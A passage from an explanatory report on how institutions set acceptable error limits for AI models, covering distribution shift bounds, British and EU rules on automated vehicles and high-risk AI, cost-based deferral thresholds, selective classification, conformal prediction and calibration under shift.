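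$$E \leq (1-\pi)u + \pi = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

The bound is now 5.1%, about fifty times higher than before. Even 300,000 familiar test cases without a failure would lower it only to 5.0%. A random sample of 3,000 future inputs would contain about 150 of the new kind, so a test that contains none was not a random sample of future inputs. Adding more familiar inputs would not make it one.

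This is a worst case. Models seldom fail on every unfamiliar input, and Koh and colleagues found real shifts that reduced performance only slightly. If the institution assumes that the model gets at most 20% of the new inputs wrong, the bound falls to 1.1%, but almost all of that 1.1% then comes from the assumption rather than the test.

Restricting the use can do what more testing can't. If the hospital group sends every new kind of scan to its doctors, who are wrong on 2%, the bound for all scans falls to about 0.2%:

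$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 0.002$$

The group can get this result without evidence about the model's accuracy on the new scans, but it must be able to recognise them. If one in five still reaches the model, the bound rises to about 1.2%. This is the main reason institutions write down an intended use or an operational design domain as well as measuring error.

### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

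Great Britain has chosen to judge self-driving vehicles against human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government published a draft in its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*. The Secretary of State must have particular regard to the Statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must assess every year how well the vehicles in service perform against it.

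The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed on little except that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, and the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the Secretary of State. The draft adopts the first standard and requires safety "equivalent" to that of a competent and careful driver, although the Act would allow a higher standard. This is already stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted.

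Some respondents still found the "careful and competent driver" standard unambitious for a machine that never drinks or gets tired. The government answers that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard also fit a careful and competent driver. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same words, and a stricter British rule could delay vehicles that would prevent injuries. The argument about delay depends on evidence that the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, and authorisation has to establish that first.

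"Careful and competent" is also vague. Participants in government-commissioned workshops gave it moderate support but often found it ambiguous. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it more concretely as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft instead defines the standard through behaviours. A vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users, respond to the emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. Its designers should consider the territory where it will operate.

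### Why the British draft has no number

A respondent and a workshop participant suggested numerical standards, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest few per cent of them. The government objects that British trials are too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates also vary between types of road, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and nobody can count a vehicle's collisions in service before authorising it.

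The figures on deaths support the government's position. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, according to the formula for failure-free tests. The consultation paper cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles, less than a tenth of that distance.

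Less serious events can be measured over far fewer miles. Waymo reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over the same distance, and a separate study of insurance claims, using data from Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The case against a numerical limit is therefore strong for the first authorisations but looks weaker for later ones, because a limit on injury crashes or insurance claims might well be workable once large fleets are driving in Britain.

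Behavioural standards have their own weakness, which is that good behaviour in a test is much less reliable evidence about a trained model than about a person. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. An examiner can pass a human learner after about 40 minutes because someone who handles a few roundabouts sensibly can usually handle the rest. But D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with equal test scores can rely on different cues, so a vehicle might give way to every pedestrian in its test and still fail to recognise one carrying a large mirror. Simulation and track tests can cover many more situations than a driving examiner could, but only those that someone has thought to include. The main safeguard against what the tests missed is the yearly assessment of vehicles in service,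 which only works after the vehicles are on the road.

The principle about territory deals directly with distribution shift. Any comparison with human drivers must be with sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances. Waymo's results come from American roads and mostly compare its vehicles with ordinary drivers, so they could not show on their own that a vehicle meets the British standard.

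The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the Statement is still a draft. The industry association techUK reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department for Transport will now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to present the final version to Parliament in 2027. techUK supports the choice of behaviours over numbers, which is unsurprising for an industry body, but also asks for further guidance on how to apply them.

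### The EU's duty to judge residual risk

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on error and does not use human performance as a benchmark. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI-based safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

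The European Commission's *Article 9* (online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026) requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for those it can't eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not define "acceptable" or specify who judges it, so in practice the provider judges first.

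Legal scholars disagree about which criterion this implies. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Some scholars think the softer final wording allows a provider to stop when further safety measures would cost more than the harm they prevent. Scholars also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can justify a higher risk. EU law on medical devices explicitly weighs risk against benefit, but Article 9 doesn't mention benefit. The answer could determine whether a tool that finds tumours and one that allocates staff bonuses have to meet the same limit.

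Article 9 is more specific about testing. Providers must test a system before selling it or putting it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that were defined beforehand and suit its intended purpose. A provider therefore can't measure an error rate of 3% and then set the limit at 3%. It could still choose a generous limit in advance, and little would prevent that unless an outside body or a regulator examined the choice.

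The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A declared accuracy of 94% may not hold on a hospital's new scanner, but the hospital can compare its own results with that figure and has a reason to complain if they are much worse.

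These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

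Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and later units of the same type and model share the exemption. This leaves a large gap for fixed models, because a distribution shift doesn't change their design. A private bank could buy a credit model in November 2027 and keep using it after its accuracy collapsed in a recession, without the provider ever coming under Article 9. Retraining the model might count as a significant change and trigger the duties, which gives the provider a reason not to retrain it. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and other laws, such as those on banking, still apply.

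### Averages that hide a badly served group

A model can meet any of these criteria on average and still do badly for some of the people it affects. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of cases and the model's error rate for that group is $e_g$, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_g w_g e_g$$

Suppose a model is wrong for 26% of a group that makes up 4% of patients, and for 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2%, the same as the doctors' in the hospital example.

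A test of ordinary size may not reveal the problem. Of 3,000 test cases, about 120 would come from this group. Even if the model got all 120 right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for the group would be about 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for patients overall. If the tester checks 20 groups of this size and wants to be 95% confident about all of them at once, the bound for each rises to about 4.9%. To lower this group's bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 cases from that group alone.

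The same thing can happen on the roads. If self-driving vehicles cut yearly deaths among car occupants from 700 to 400 but raised deaths among cyclists from 100 to 150, total deaths would fall by 250 while cycling became 50% more dangerous. According to the British consultation paper, overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft principle is weaker. Under it, vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which seems to allow a proportionate one.

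In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at the firm Stewarts, criticise other parts of the wording. They object that "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. They also want vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only "seek to" minimise it, as in the draft. The EU's Article 9 is similarly soft. It requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but sets no separate limit for any of these groups.

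An institution can set such a limit itself, for example by requiring an error rate below 5% in every group. In the earlier example, the hospital would then send patients in the group with the 26% error rate to its doctors. If the doctors are wrong for 2% of these patients, the overall error rate falls to about 1%.

But the doctors may also do badly with this group. If they are wrong for 30% of its patients, the same limit sends the group to doctors who make more mistakes than the model. A hospital can tell which situation it is in only if it has measured its doctors' errors for each group, and it may be unable to do that if its demographic records are as incomplete as those Kelly and colleagues found in breast screening.

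## How does an acceptable error become a rule for when the model may act alone?

An acceptance criterion covers thousands of cases, but the institution has to decide for each one whether to act on the model's output or defer to a person. It usually decides by comparing the model's score with a threshold. It can set that threshold based on how harmful each possible mistake would be, or by using a maximum error rate and a set of cases with known answers.

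### Deriving the limits from costs

C. K. Chow published the cost-based rule in 1970, after an earlier paper on character recognition. Under this rule, the system defers when the expected cost of acting on the model's output exceeds the cost of a review.

Suppose a screening service counts a missed disease as a cost of 50, a false alarm as 5 and a review as 1. If a patient has probability $p$ of disease and the reviewer never makes mistakes, the expected costs are

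$$\text{clear: } 50p \qquad \text{flag: } 5(1-p) \qquad \text{review: } 1$$

Clearing a patient has a lower expected loss than a review if $50p < 1$, so the service clears anyone with $p$ below 0.02. Flagging has a lower expected loss than a review if $5(1-p) < 1$, so it flags anyone with $p$ above 0.80. It sends everyone in between for review. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, the expected loss is 5 for clearing and 4.5 for flagging, compared with 1 for a review.

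Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss for each patient also minimizes the total expected loss, provided that one patient's review doesn't affect another's. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the rule to any measure of loss with this case-by-case argument. In the simplest version, both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of $c$, so the limits are $c$ and $1-c$. At $c = 0.5$ the deferral zone disappears, because even a coin toss would have an expected loss no higher than that of a review.

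If the service had no reviewers, it would clear patients whenever $50p < 5(1-p)$, or when $p$ is below about 0.09. Many classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5, which would lead to much higher expected losses here.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include the reviewer's own mistakes in the cost of a review. If the screening service's reviewer is right 95% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease, a review costs

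$$1 + 0.05\,[50p + 5(1-p)] = 1.25 + 2.25p$$

The two limits become

$$50p < 1.25 + 2.25p \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{1.25}{47.75} \approx 0.026$$

$$5(1-p) < 1.25 + 2.25p \;\Rightarrow\; p > \frac{3.75}{7.25} \approx 0.52$$

The deferral zone narrows because the reviewer's mistakes increase the expected loss from each review, while the expected losses from clearing and flagging stay the same. The upper limit moves much further than the lower one. At an 80% chance of disease, the reviewer's mistakes are mostly misses and add about 2.05 to the expected loss from each review. At a 2% chance, they are mostly false alarms and add only 0.30. If the reviewer's accuracy fell to 61%, the zone would disappear.

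A single accuracy figure can hide how often a reviewer makes each kind of error, so a service should measure the two error rates separately. Suppose another reviewer misses 15% of diseased patients but wrongly flags only 3% of healthy ones. If a tenth of the reviewed patients have the disease, this reviewer is right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than the first. But the upper limit is now about 0.31, because the extra misses do so much harm.

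Yu and colleagues prove that deferral raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. But deferral can sometimes reduce the average loss even when the reviewer is less accurate. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of disease and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If the model cleared such patients, it would be right 95% of the time, but the average loss would be 2.5 per patient, compared with about 1.7 with a review. The reviewer would make twice as many mistakes, but most would be false alarms, which do less harm than missed disease.

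### When reviewers are scarce

The same costs can determine which patients to review when the number of reviews is fixed. Yu and colleagues show that reviews should go where each saves the most compared with the lower-cost option of clearing or flagging the patient. With the 95% reviewer, a review saves about 3.0 for a patient at 9% but only about 0.1 for a patient at 50%. Sending reviewers the patients about whom the model is least certain would therefore waste most of their time.

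If the service has only enough reviewers for patients whose review saves at least 1, it can account for the shortage by counting each review as a loss of 2 instead of 1. The limits then become about 0.047 and 0.38.

### How well the cost rule works with real probabilities

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, show that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. But errors matter only if they put a case on the wrong side of a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

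The limit that matters most in screening is the hardest to check. Suppose the service follows 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of about 2% and finds 20 cases of disease. The 95% interval for their true risk runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the data can't establish whether that risk is above or below 0.026.

Yu and colleagues tested Chow's rule on a fixed model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. They assigned illustrative costs of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a cut-off of 50% and no reviews, the average cost was about 2.6 per day, inferred from the percentage saving they report. Adjusting the cut-off to suit the costs reduced this to 0.596, still without reviews. Chow's rule reduced it to 0.416 by sending 31% of days to a simulated reviewer who was always right. Most of the saving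 therefore came from choosing a better cut-off, which an institution can do without hiring reviewers.

They also trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with a ranking score of 0.889 against 0.869, but its cost was 0.567 per day and it deferred 44% of days. Applying the rule required determining whether the risk of error on an apparently safe day was above 1%, and the second model had been trained on only 1,195 days, about 100 of which contained errors. It beat Chow's rule on six of twelve other classifiers. Chow's rule is simpler and seems a reasonable default for a well-calibrated model on familiar data.

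### Setting an error limit instead of a price

Many institutions would rather not put a price on a missed cancer. Selective classification lets them state a maximum error rate instead. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the trade-off with a selection function $g(x)$, which is 1 if the model acts and 0 if it defers. Selective risk $R$ is the model's average loss on the cases where it acts, and $\phi$ is its coverage:

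$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate. An institution can fix the error rate and maximise coverage, a problem *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) examines. A service with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to fix coverage and minimise the error rate.

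A threshold that met the limit on past cases may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method that allows for this. The institution supplies an error limit $r^*$, an accepted probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and $N$ labelled cases that the model did not learn from. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by the model's confidence and set a trial threshold at the middle case.
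2. Count the $n$ cases at or above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 N \rceil}$$

4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold so that the model acts on more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the search range each time, for $\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ rounds.

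The equation gives the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely. With no errors, it reduces to the earlier formula for failure-free tests. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds corrects for trying several thresholds. For example, 3,000 accepted cases without an error give a 95% bound of 0.10% if the institution fixed the threshold in advance, but about 0.18% if it tried 12 thresholds.

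*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) explains that picking the best-looking of $L$ thresholds without this correction can raise the chance of failure from $\delta$ to as much as $L\delta$. With ten thresholds and a nominal 5%, the upper limit would be 50%. The real figure is usually lower because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same patients, but in the paper's simulations the uncorrected method still did not reliably meet its guarantee.

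An institution can also avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers both the correction and this split. It assesses mathematical answers using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its guarantee applies to the whole frozen pipeline, so changing a preprocessing step would require a new test even if the model stayed the same.

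### What a guaranteed error rate costs in coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their method to image classifiers with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the model was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With an error limit of 2%, it could act on 85% of new images, and with a limit of 1%, on 79%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it could act on only 21% with the 2% limit. The measured error rate on new images stayed below the guaranteed bound in all 38 results they report.

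The method needs the confidence score only to rank cases, so the score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. A poor ranking lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest class score with a measure of how much its answer varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. When each method let the model act on 60% of images, the first gave an error rate of 10% and the second more than 20%. If the ranking is bad enough, the final bound may exceed the institution's limit, so someone has to check the bound before using the threshold.

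Selective classification has a more serious problem in screening. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that clears everyone is wrong only 1% of the time. It would satisfy a 2% error limit at full coverage while missing every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv count all errors equally and name separate control of false positives and false negatives as future work. A hospital would need either a limit on misses or a loss that gives them more weight. To weight the loss, it would have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the error limit was meant to avoid.

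Deferral can't usually bring the error rate down to zero either. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a strategy that defers a new case whenever two candidate rules that fit all the training data disagree about it. If one candidate is exactly right and the labels contain no noise, the model never makes a mistake when it acts. With a finite list of candidates, the share of deferred cases also shrinks as training data accumulate. With an infinite list, such as every straight-line boundary between two classes, the strategy defers every case under some data distributions. In mammography, no candidate can be exactly right, because some cancers leave no trace on the image.

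### Learning which cases to give the reviewer

A reviewer may be excellent on one kind of image and poor on another. Learning to defer takes this into account by estimating the reviewer's errors from the input. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the approach, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) summarises as including human decisions in the cost function. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the reviewer misses disease in a diseased patient with image $x$, and $a(x)$ the probability of a false alarm in a healthy one, the screening service should defer when

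$$1 + 50\,p\,m(x) + 5(1-p)\,a(x) < \min\{50p,\; 5(1-p)\}$$

Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of disease, and flagging either one has an expected loss of 2. The reviewer is right 99% of the time on images like the first patient's, so a review has an expected loss of 1.32 and the service defers to the reviewer. The reviewer is right only 80% of the time on images like the second patient's, so a review would have an expected loss of 7.4 and the service flags that patient directly.

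To train such a rule, developers need cases with both the true answer and the reviewer's decision. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, the part that decides whether to defer. A network can't easily learn from a count of mistakes, because small changes to its parameters usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute that leads to the same best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that training with such substitutes may still fail to find a combination that would make no mistakes with the reviewer's help, even when the available models include one.

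Training the classifier and rejector together lets the classifier concentrate on the cases that reviewers handle badly, but it produces a new classifier that the institution would have to test again. Developers can instead keep the model fixed and train only the rejector. Yu and colleagues tried two versions of this on the river data. Their daily costs were 1.048 and 1.310, both higher than the cost of using the model with a better cut-off and no reviewers. This was a weak test of the original methods, because the rejectors learned from just 707 days of data and from simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time.

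A hospital's reviewers may also change. If an experienced radiologist retires, a rejector trained on her decisions may keep sending her successor the cases that only she read well. Later methods allow for several experts, or for a population of experts instead of particular people, but they need more records of human decisions.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers. In the most common version, the institution runs the fixed model on $n$ labelled cases and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. It chooses an error limit $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

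$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $\hat{q}$. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer with a score no higher than $\hat{q}$:

$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \leq \hat{q}\} \qquad P(y \in C(x)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions, so it falls within the first $k$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof works for any model, but a bad one will produce large, unhelpful sets.

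With 999 labelled patients and a 5% error limit, the service uses the 950th-lowest score as its cutoff. If that score is 0.7, patients whose predicted chance of disease is below 30% get a set containing only "healthy", those above 70% get only "disease", and those in between get both. Even when the conformal guarantee holds exactly, acting on the single answers and deferring the rest can be a poor screening rule. Under the earlier costs, clearing a patient with a 29% chance of disease has an expected cost of 14.5, while a perfect review costs 1.

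The guarantee also applies to all patients as a group. "Coverage" in conformal prediction is the share of sets that contain the true answer, and a set with both possible answers always contains it. If 40% of patients get both, all the errors fall among the other 60%. An overall error limit of 5% therefore allows the model to be wrong on up to 8.3% of the patients for whom it acts alone.

Conformal risk control lets the institution limit a more relevant kind of error, such as the share of all screened patients whom the model wrongly clears. Let $L_i(t)$ be 1 if labelled patient $i$ has the disease but falls below the clearing limit $t$, and 0 otherwise. The service uses the highest $t$ that satisfies

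$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

Adding the 1 counts the next patient as a missed case. If the service has 9,999 labelled patients and will accept one miss per 1,000 people screened, it can raise the clearing limit until the model would have wrongly cleared nine of those patients.

These guarantees hold on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, but each hospital has only one. If many hospitals followed the 999-patient procedure, nearly half would have true coverage below 95%, usually by about a percentage point or less. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, each hospital has a stated probability of meeting its bound. A regulator who wants every hospital to stay within a limit should probably ask for this guarantee, even though it lets the model act on fewer cases.

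The simple proof of risk control requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter, but the error rate among accepted cases can rise. If a model makes 5 errors on 100 accepted cases and a stricter threshold removes 10 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with this by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on any single case. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) bounds the share of accepted cases and the errors among them separately, which allows an institution to set the threshold once and reuse it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves its guarantee only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and warns readers not to present it as anything stronger. A buyer who sees "guaranteed risk" in a product description should ask which of these guarantees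 the vendor means.

The four approaches require different things from the institution, and some take no account of how many reviews it can afford.

| Method | What the institution supplies | Where review capacity enters | What must hold for future cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review; the reviewer's error rates | As a higher price per review | The model's probabilities stay calibrated and reviewers keep the same error rates |
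| Guaranteed-risk threshold | Error limit, confidence level, labelled cases | Only in a later check on how many cases the threshold defers | Cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones |
| Learning to defer | Costs; labelled cases with the reviewers' decisions | In some versions, as a limit on workload | Both the cases and the reviewers' behaviour resemble the training records |
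| Conformal prediction and risk control | Error limit and labelled cases; in some versions a confidence level | Only in a later check on how many cases the threshold defers | Old and new cases are exchangeable |

A distribution shift can break every condition in the last column.

### Changing the limits without changing the model

An institution can change any of these limits without retraining the model, as the London breast-screening team did with its threshold. The screening service could change its limits from 0.026 and 0.52 to 0.047 and 0.38 while two reviewers are on leave, and change them back when the reviewers return.

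Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, describes a system in which a language model reads a statement and assigns probabilities to "yes", "no" and "TBD", which means that the evidence is insufficient. Operators set thresholds on these probabilities and can change them, for instance to send more cases to review during an audit. For each case, the system records the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final decision. If a customer asks why the system rejected her request in March after sending a similar one to a person in February, an auditor can see whether the model or the threshold had changed.

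The evidence for the system itself is more limited. Chandrasekaran, who works for the company Simple Machine Mind, tested the model mostly on public collections of sentence pairs, not on decisions from a working business. Of 14,064 test cases that should have been "TBD", the model answered "yes" to 1,729 and "no" to 1,143, so with default settings it acted on about a fifth of the cases it should have deferred. Its average confidence in the wrong "yes" answers was 74%, so a modest confidence threshold would let many of them through. The paper doesn't test whether operators choose good thresholds.

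Keeping a log doesn't preserve a statistical guarantee. An operator who picks a new threshold after looking at last month's errors is searching for the one that looks best, as in the oncology example, but over months and without any correction. The institution can avoid this by certifying several thresholds before the system goes into use. Operators can then switch among them freely, as long as future cases still resemble the labelled ones. For 3,000 accepted cases without an error, certifying twenty thresholds instead of one raises the 95% bound on the error rate from 0.10% to about 0.20%. That seems a small increase to accept for being able to respond to a staff shortage on the same day.

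## Do uncertainty estimates stay reliable when inputs shift?

Suppose the screening service assigns a loss of 50 to a missed case and a loss of 1 to a review by a perfect reviewer, so it clears every patient whose stated risk of disease is below 2%. Clearing a patient with a 1% risk has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from a review. Then the hospital changes its scanner, and 6% of the patients with a stated risk of 1% turn out to have the disease. Clearing one of them now has an expected loss of 50 × 0.06 = 3, three times the loss from a review. The service is still following its rule correctly, but the rule now clears patients who should be reviewed.

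If the service knew how wrong the stated risks were, it could correct for the error. Suppose every patient's odds of disease have risen by the same factor. A rise from 1% to 6% multiplies the odds by about 6.3, so a true risk of 2% now corresponds to a stated risk of about 0.3%, and the service could clear only patients below that. This works as long as patients with higher scores still have the disease more often. If the new scanner hides some tumours completely, the model may give those patients its lowest scores, and no threshold will catch them unless it sends almost everyone to review. A shift can therefore make the probabilities wrong, or make the model confident about the cases it gets wrong.

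### Tests of calibration since 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and also tested the methods on news articles, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. One method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant $T$ chosen on familiar data. For two classes, this is the recalibration formula given earlier with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1/T$. Another method, an ensemble, averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points.

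On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the median calibration error across the distortions was 0.127 with no correction, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 with an ensemble of ten networks. For the worst quarter of distortions, the errors were at least 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110, respectively. Both methods helped, but neither kept calibration close to its original level under heavy distortion. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. Good calibration on familiar data didn't usually carry over to shifted data. The DNA test mixed ten known types of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, and even with the best method, more than 35% of the predictions that met a 90% confidence threshold were wrong.

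Those networks are now old, and most of the distortions were artificial. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles still helped.

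Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best correction for a single model was to add photographs of textures to the labelled images used for recalibration, about one for every ten. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans. No label is correct for a picture of a texture, so the correction probably lowers the model's confidence in general. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. A hospital that used this method might send more ordinary patients to review but make fewer confident mistakes on unusual ones. With ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse under shift too, so an institution can't assume that two methods that help separately will help when combined.

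The size of the shift also matters. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration helped current image models under mild distortion but could be worse than no correction under severe distortion. An institution that recalibrates on old data is therefore relying on the next shift being small.

### When the confident answers are wrong

Deferral can work with badly calibrated probabilities if the model's errors are still concentrated among its least confident answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite images. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn images into features, keeping the encoders' weights fixed, and then simulated cloud and other disturbances. At the highest cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but a confidence threshold still accepted nearly all the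 images. Thick cloud may make some images impossible to classify, which partly excuses the low accuracy, but the classifiers should have been less confident.

Tests on clear images would not have revealed how much calibration worsens under cloud. On two of the datasets, encoders pretrained on satellite images had a calibration error of 0.023 in clear conditions, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs had 0.024. Under heavy cloud, the errors rose to 0.44 and 0.25. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not restore calibration. Each ensemble's members shared one frozen encoder, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, which may be why ensembles look less useful here than in the earlier tests. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

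Deferring uncertain cases for review can lower accuracy on the cases the model keeps. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on tissue slides from unfamiliar clinics and scanners. With one method, accuracy on the remaining slides fell as the model deferred more, so choosing slides for review at random would have been better. Deferral improved accuracy with the paper's own method. Confident errors are also common in medical models that answer questions about images. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits on brain scans in which mean confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

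### Why conformal guarantees need exchangeable cases

Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it can also become unreliable when inputs shift. Its proof relies on exchangeability, which makes a new patient's score equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. If a new scanner raises the scores of correct answers, a new patient's score is more likely to rank near the top. If only 880 of every 1,000 new patients score at or below a threshold set for 95% coverage, coverage falls to 88%.

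*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied tasks whose data changed with COVID-19. On the tasks it calls catastrophic, the scores rose sharply, and the largest gap between their old and new cumulative distributions was between 0.68 and 0.96. If a gap of 0.68 fell at the threshold, coverage would drop from 95% to 27%.

It is possible to put a limit on the loss. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Since "the set contains the true answer" is one such event,

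$$P_{use}(y \in C(x)) \geq 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}$$

*C-GRPO* (2026) states a bound of this kind. If the nominal coverage is 95% and the distance is 0.05, real coverage is at least 90%. But a change of scanner can produce a much larger distance. If a classifier shown equal numbers of old and new images can identify the scanner 90% of the time, the distance is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the bound guarantees at most 15% coverage.

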